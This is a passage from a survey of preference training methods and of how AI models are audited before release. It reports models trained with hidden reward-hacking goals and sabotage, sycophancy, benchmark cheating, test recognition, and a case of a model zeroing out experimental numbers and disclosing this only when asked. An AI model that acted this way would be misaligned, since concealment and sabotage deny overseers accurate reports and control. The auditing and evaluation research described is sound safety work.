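The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier labeled the preferred text in each training pair and scored the results, so the true reward was known. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores.

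GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. It preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. This modest margin depended on the judge. GPT-4 made the same comparison and favoured DPO 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% when it was asked just which was better. The human raters agreed with one another on 65% of these choices.

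The dialogue experiment has no real PPO result because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model they had used as the starting point for DPO. As a rough substitute, they generated 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO did about as well as this compute-heavy method or better. It was also the only computationally efficient method to beat the answers that people had preferred in the dataset.

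### Training against factual errors

DPO needs pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, but a person does not have to choose it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used automatically ranked pairs to reduce false statements in short biographies and answers to medical questions. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, then scored them with FactScore, an automatic checker that Koh had helped to develop. FactScore splits an answer into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. In each pair, they marked the answer with the larger share of supported claims as better.

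Tian and colleagues compared the result with Llama-2-Chat, an RLHF-trained model of the same size (7 billion parameters). Wrong claims fell from 6.3 to 2.8 per biography and from 6.7 to 3.0 per medical answer. The abstract reports that error rates fell by 53% and 50%, but the accuracy figures in the results imply 47% for biographies, where accuracy rose from 77.4% to 88.0%, and 50% for medical answers. Each biography also contained about two fewer correct claims, and each medical answer contained nearly four more.

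FactScore was both the training target and the main measure, so the model could have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. To test this, the researchers asked people to check 25 answers from each of two versions of an older Llama model. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the gain seems real. However, GPT-4 judged the FactScore-trained model more fluent than its starting point in only 33% of cases.

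They also tried a version that needs no Wikipedia article. They asked a model the same question 20 times and treated consistent answers as a sign of truth. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, one form of this method reduced the average number of errors in Llama 2's biographies from 6.5 to 3.7, but the average number of correct claims also fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7.

### When PPO does better

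DPO may have won early comparisons partly because the competing methods were badly tuned. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained with a standard PPO set-up solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems, down from 38.6% before that training. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised this to 44.4%. On the dialogue data used in the DPO paper, GPT-4 rated the tuned PPO model's answers better 42% of the time and the DPO model's better 30% of the time, with the rest ties.

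They also compared the methods on safety and on competitive programming. Iterative DPO, in the table below, repeats the process on new answers that the model wrote. Helpfulness is scored relative to an existing public model.

| Training method | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
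| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

Part of the gap comes from the data. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may differ greatly from what the model itself would write. In an early attempt, only 55.4% of the DPO model's answers were safe. Further fine-tuning on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label brought it to the 95.8% in the table. Iterative DPO closed the rest of the safety gap, but it needed a reward model to label the new answers, making it less simple than DPO, and its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

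The gap between PPO and DPO is widest in programming, the result that has the least to do with human preferences. The model trained with PPO learned from whether its programs passed automatic tests. The model trained with DPO learned only from a fixed collection of correct and incorrect programs, and ended up writing many meaningless fragments. These results favour reinforcement learning when a developer has a dependable automatic test.

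### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured also occurs without a separate reward model. The DPO paper had asked whether a slight late drop in its dialogue results was an example. A partly different team, again including Finn, investigated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, varying the penalty strength β. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

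Suppose, for example, that one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both the same probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that gives each a 50% chance has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on an answer nobody has rated. In RLHF, the model would write that unrated answer during training, so the reward model would score it and the penalty would apply.

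The problem was smaller in larger models, and in a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin rather than an ever-larger one. A developer can also raise β or stop training early. Choosing when to stop is difficult, though, because neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly predicted the quality of its answers well. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this applies to much larger ones.

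### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which were +2 and −1 in the example above. If they were −1 and −4 instead, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, but the model would be only about a third as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer. The probability that both answers lose would have to go to other answers.

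Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on preference pairs can make a bad answer more likely. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. They then used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In their analysis, the effect comes from pairs whose two answers are very similar in the model's internal representation, because making one answer less likely also makes the other less likely. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals in their experiments.

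Rafailov and colleagues had argued in their 2024 study that a fall in the probability of preferred answers is not a fault in itself. Developers normally fine-tune the reference model on those answers first, so almost any change from it makes them less likely. In the study's experiments, win rates first rose and then declined as this happened. This is compatible with the paper by Razin and colleagues, who call the fall benign when the probability moves to other good answers. Developers need to check what the model now writes, because they cannot tell benign cases from harmful ones by the loss alone.

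### Olmo 3 and delta learning

DPO remains in use, mostly as one of several training stages. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models that used it or a close variant. Lambert thinks that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can achieve better results.

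The Allen Institute for AI used DPO to improve reasoning in its open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), earlier work had presented preference training mainly as a way to align models with human values. The Olmo team found that training the model to imitate some of the good answers they had collected no longer helped, but pairing those answers with much worse ones made them useful again.

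The idea came from Scott Geng, a student of Koh's, and colleagues. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. Geng and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that used strong models to produce its preferred answers. When they took the preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model instead, the trained model performed about as well as with the original recipe, averaging 0.4 points higher. In another test, training a model on preferred answers from one that was worse at school mathematics still raised the trained model's mathematics score by 5.5 points.

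For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Nobody compared the two answers. The larger model's was assumed to be better, which is probably true on average for reasoning, but there is less reason to believe it for other qualities.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with users to please them, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after the DPO stage. The increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the large-against-small pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

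### Whose preferences, and about what?

In Olmo 3, DPO made the model favour the answers marked as preferred, as its loss is designed to do. Alignment also requires those labels to reflect what developers and users intend, and DPO's derivation does not establish that they do. The same formula applies whether the preferred answer is the one a person liked, the one with more support in Wikipedia or the one from a bigger model. Lambert notes that most DPO training now uses preferences labelled by a strong AI model, so the link to human preferences is often indirect.

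RLHF has the same limitation, since its reward model learns from the same kind of comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula also treats every choice as a noisy measurement of one underlying score. Raters who disagree because they want different things therefore produce nearly equal scores, while raters who share a mistaken belief produce a clearly higher score for the option that reflects it.

Mitchell's factuality work partly avoids this problem because it replaced approval with something a third party can check. The check requires a reliable reference text, and the version based on the model's confidence fails where the model is consistently wrong. When people cannot check the work, as with a long proof or a plan with distant consequences, their comparisons record only which answer looks better. This is the scalable oversight problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and fitting the comparisons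 better does not solve it.

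## How can anyone find out what a model will do before relying on it?

Developers have to check what a model learned, whatever method they used to train it. Bowman and Steinhardt both started with benchmarks, which mostly measure what a model can do. Both have since moved towards alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend.

### SNLI and its shortcut

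At Stanford, Bowman built the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), the large collection of English examples used in his thesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) reported in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* that it has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of its kind. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that online workers created the pairs by reading the caption of an image and writing sentences that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

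A model is given a caption and a second sentence, and has to label the second sentence as following from the caption, contradicting it, or neither. If the caption is "A man plays guitar on a street corner", then "A man is making music" follows from it, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man needs money" might be true or false.

The workers had unintentionally left clues in their sentences. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan, Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence of each pair alone. It chose the right label about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Words such as "nobody" were a sign of contradiction. A model could therefore do fairly well on SNLI without comparing the two sentences, the skill the dataset was supposed to measure.

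### Forecasting benchmark scores

Steinhardt co-authored two of the most widely used benchmarks for language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests. Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student whom Steinhardt co-advised at Berkeley, led both projects.

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Steinhardt gave the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. For June 2022, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. They had considered results this high very unlikely.

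The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have looked too high. But the longer-term forecast was also too low. The forecasters expected a little over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly optimistic, but OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% in September 2024.

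Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he had given. Progress fell short of the first year's forecasts on only one of the four benchmarks, the one that measured resistance to adversarial examples.

### A model with a hidden goal

High scores on MMLU or MATH are no evidence that a model will use its abilities as its users intend. Auditors look for evidence of whether it will, but without an answer key they cannot easily tell whether they have missed something. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which Bowman co-wrote, dealt with this by giving auditors a model whose trainers already knew its problem.

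The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF by exploiting their flaws. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained this goal into the model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit most of these biases and conceal why it did so.

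The researchers left a few biases out of the second stage. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a public one, it also exploited the omitted biases. This suggests it had learned a general aim, not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the goal. They examined the model's internal activity, searched its training data and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

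Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025), again including Bowman, built three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The first played the same game and found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity, as it had for the human teams.

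The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from those without it. The third searches widely for worrying behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that it found 7 out of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. The 42% figure may be too high, because they had also used the game to develop the agent.

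### Auditing at Anthropic in 2026

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to tell which were which.

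He worked from the output of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates situations for the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Donating open source Petri*.

Bowman classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying each of the three saboteurs. Petri alone would have exposed only one of them. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but hid that evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

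These saboteurs were fairly easy to catch because nobody had trained them to avoid detection. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. But the two harmless models behaved worse than released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. A model that only did slightly worse work than it could would be much harder to catch, because each poor result might be an ordinary mistake. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents investigate such cases effectively.

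Two months later, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, again including Bowman, published a larger test called *AuditBench* (2026). They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, using four combinations of training methods, which produced 56 models. They also trained every model not to confess when asked. An auditing agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours. It succeeded if at least one was right.

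The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. These tools use a second model to write many varied openings and collect the audited model's continuations. For example, one audited model gave unusually warm feedback only to Anthropic researchers. The agent had this model write messages in the role of a user, and some of the messages were from people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent sent these back to the model, it saw the model's behaviour change.

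Tools for examining internal activity were less useful overall, though one of them raised detection of a model opposed to AI regulation from 0% to 88% under one training method. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent might try a tool a few times and go back to chatting, or see the behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. A tool that works well when tested separately may therefore add little to an actual audit.

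Anthropic's alignment team has also looked for bad behaviour that nobody planted. In April 2026, its *Alignment Science Blog* reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. In July, the blog published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code or helped with fraud during simulated work. In one, Anthropic found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had replaced some of the numbers in a training experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only when asked directly.

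### Searching for rare behaviour

Transluce, the nonprofit that Steinhardt leads, trains AI models to find prompts that bring out a stated behaviour in another model. Such a model is an investigator agent. The method comes from Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. In its simplest form, the investigator receives a target response, y, and has to find a prompt, x, that leads the other model to produce it. Training has three stages:

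1. The researchers give the model under test a large number of ordinary prompts and record its responses. They then train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the response.
2. The investigator proposes several prompts for each target response. The researchers calculate how likely each prompt makes that response, then use DPO to train the investigator to favour the more effective ones. No human preferences are involved.
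3. The investigator may by now rely on a single trick, such as asking the other model to repeat the target text. The researchers train it again with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written, which pushes it to find other approaches.

The third stage can be written as a change to the reward:

reward = log p(y|x) − λ log q(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model under test gives the response, q(x|y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would have proposed the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An obvious prompt has a high q, so it earns less reward. After one round with this penalty, an investigator that had been prompting for repetition began to write headings and opening phrases that led naturally to the target text.

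For a behaviour described in words, such as giving a particular wrong explanation, the investigator first guesses a response that would fit the description and then looks for a prompt that produces it. In tests, Li and colleagues got the target model to state falsehoods 85% of the time.

If a behaviour appears in only one answer out of 10,000, a hundred samples will miss it 99% of the time, so the investigator cannot tell which prompts are getting closer to producing it. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a stated criterion. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce uses PRBO to guide investigators trained with reinforcement learning, which have found harmful responses to ordinary-seeming prompts in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

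A standard way to get a lower limit of this kind is to have a second source write answers that show the behaviour, then calculate how likely the model under test was to write them itself. Let s(y) be a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly answer y shows the behaviour, and let g(y|x) be the probability that the second source writes it. Then

log(average of s(y) over the model's own answers) ≥ average over the second source's answers of log[s(y) × p(y|x) / g(y|x)]

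Suppose a model has two bad answers to a prompt, both with a score of 1, and gives them with probabilities of 0.00009 and 0.00001, so the true rate is 0.0001. The lower limit is exactly 0.0001 if the second source writes the two answers in the same nine-to-one proportion, but drops to 0.00006 if it writes each half the time. A poor second source therefore makes the limit less informative, but the limit is still correct. It applies to only one prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure how often real users would write similar prompts.

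*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026), which Steinhardt co-authored, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models whose weights are public. Some patterns are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, while others are just odd. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses to a given prompt and others nearly every time.

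An automated search for a behaviour finds gaps in the behaviour's definition as easily as it finds the behaviour itself. For example, an early version of the scoring rules for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people check the transcripts and revised the rules until the automated judge consistently agreed with the human reviewers. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models they studied.

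### Reading the logs

Evaluators can learn little about agents from single prompts, because an agent can take thousands of steps on one task. Benchmarks for agents usually report only whether the agent succeeded at each task. A coding model can pass by cheating, as ImpossibleBench showed, and a failure can be just as misleading. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Steinhardt, argue that evaluators must also read the logs, which record what an agent received, did and produced.

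They argue that pass-or-fail scores can misstate an agent's ability, fail to predict how useful it will be in practice, and hide dangerous steps taken on the way to a correct result. Their case study is the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a company policy. They measured how often each of 13 models would succeed at a task five times in a row.

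The logs revealed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some expected answers broke the airline's policy, some instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and some tasks had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the scores, but they also checked each one by hand.

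They then looked at the valid tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had similar scores on the benchmark. An airline that compared only their benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

Researchers can also use logs to explain a surprising score. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to 3Blue1Brown, researchers used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing logs, to trace the drop to timeouts, which occurred in 49% of the newer model's attempts and 29% of the older one's. The instructions had not mentioned a time limit.

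Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators would need to check logs even with a better benchmark, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. Nobody can read millions of words of logs, so evaluators must rely on AI judges, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That is probably true when the behaviour is giving in to a customer, but ImpossibleBench's AI monitors missed at least a third of the cheating on software repairs.

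People can reduce the problem by choosing which logs to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends, among other things, looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. But the work is still growing, and *Transect* (2026) argues that evaluators can reliably learn less from evaluations as they get longer and have more agents working in parallel.

### Models that recognise a test

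All of these methods depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would in use, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the share of cases in which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions from one training run.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model recognized tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, and that it did not always put such thoughts into words. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

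A test that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra shows why it is hard to predict a model's behaviour before relying on it. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases, so the 0% figure could mean either that Astra is better behaved or that it recognised the test. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

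Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible messages back for revision. Together, the changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the new scenarios also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models seemed to miss them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour did not always mean a better model.

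Another approach is to give the auditing model real instructions, tools and code instead of having it invent them. In Anthropic's audits for reward hacking, this raised a measure of how closely the transcripts resembled real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that those models had not been hiding their behaviour in the less realistic tests, though a model better at recognising tests might hide it.

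The more often a model recognises tests, the less auditors learn when it behaves well. If it sabotages its work in an audit, they still learn something even if it suspected a test, although it might have been playing along with an artificial scenario.

### What outsiders can see

Bowman could audit the saboteur models this way because he works for the company that made them. Outside auditors depend on what a developer lets them see, and the one team that failed in the auditing game was limited to ordinary messages.

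AuditBench makes the disadvantage look smaller, because its most successful tools did not need access to a model's internal activity. But those tools did need control over the raw text the model continues, including the user's side of a conversation, which companies' chat products do not normally allow. Transluce's investigators need the probability of a particular response, which is easy to get when the weights are public. This is one reason to study models like Llama and DeepSeek, but the results may not carry over to the closed models most people use.

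Kirgis and colleagues list several reasons for developers to restrict access, including trade secrets, privacy and the risk that published logs will end up in training data and spoil the benchmark. They propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They want developers to release the logs behind their benchmark scores this way whenever they launch a model. Developers could still choose which tests to run and whom to admit, unless someone else set the terms.
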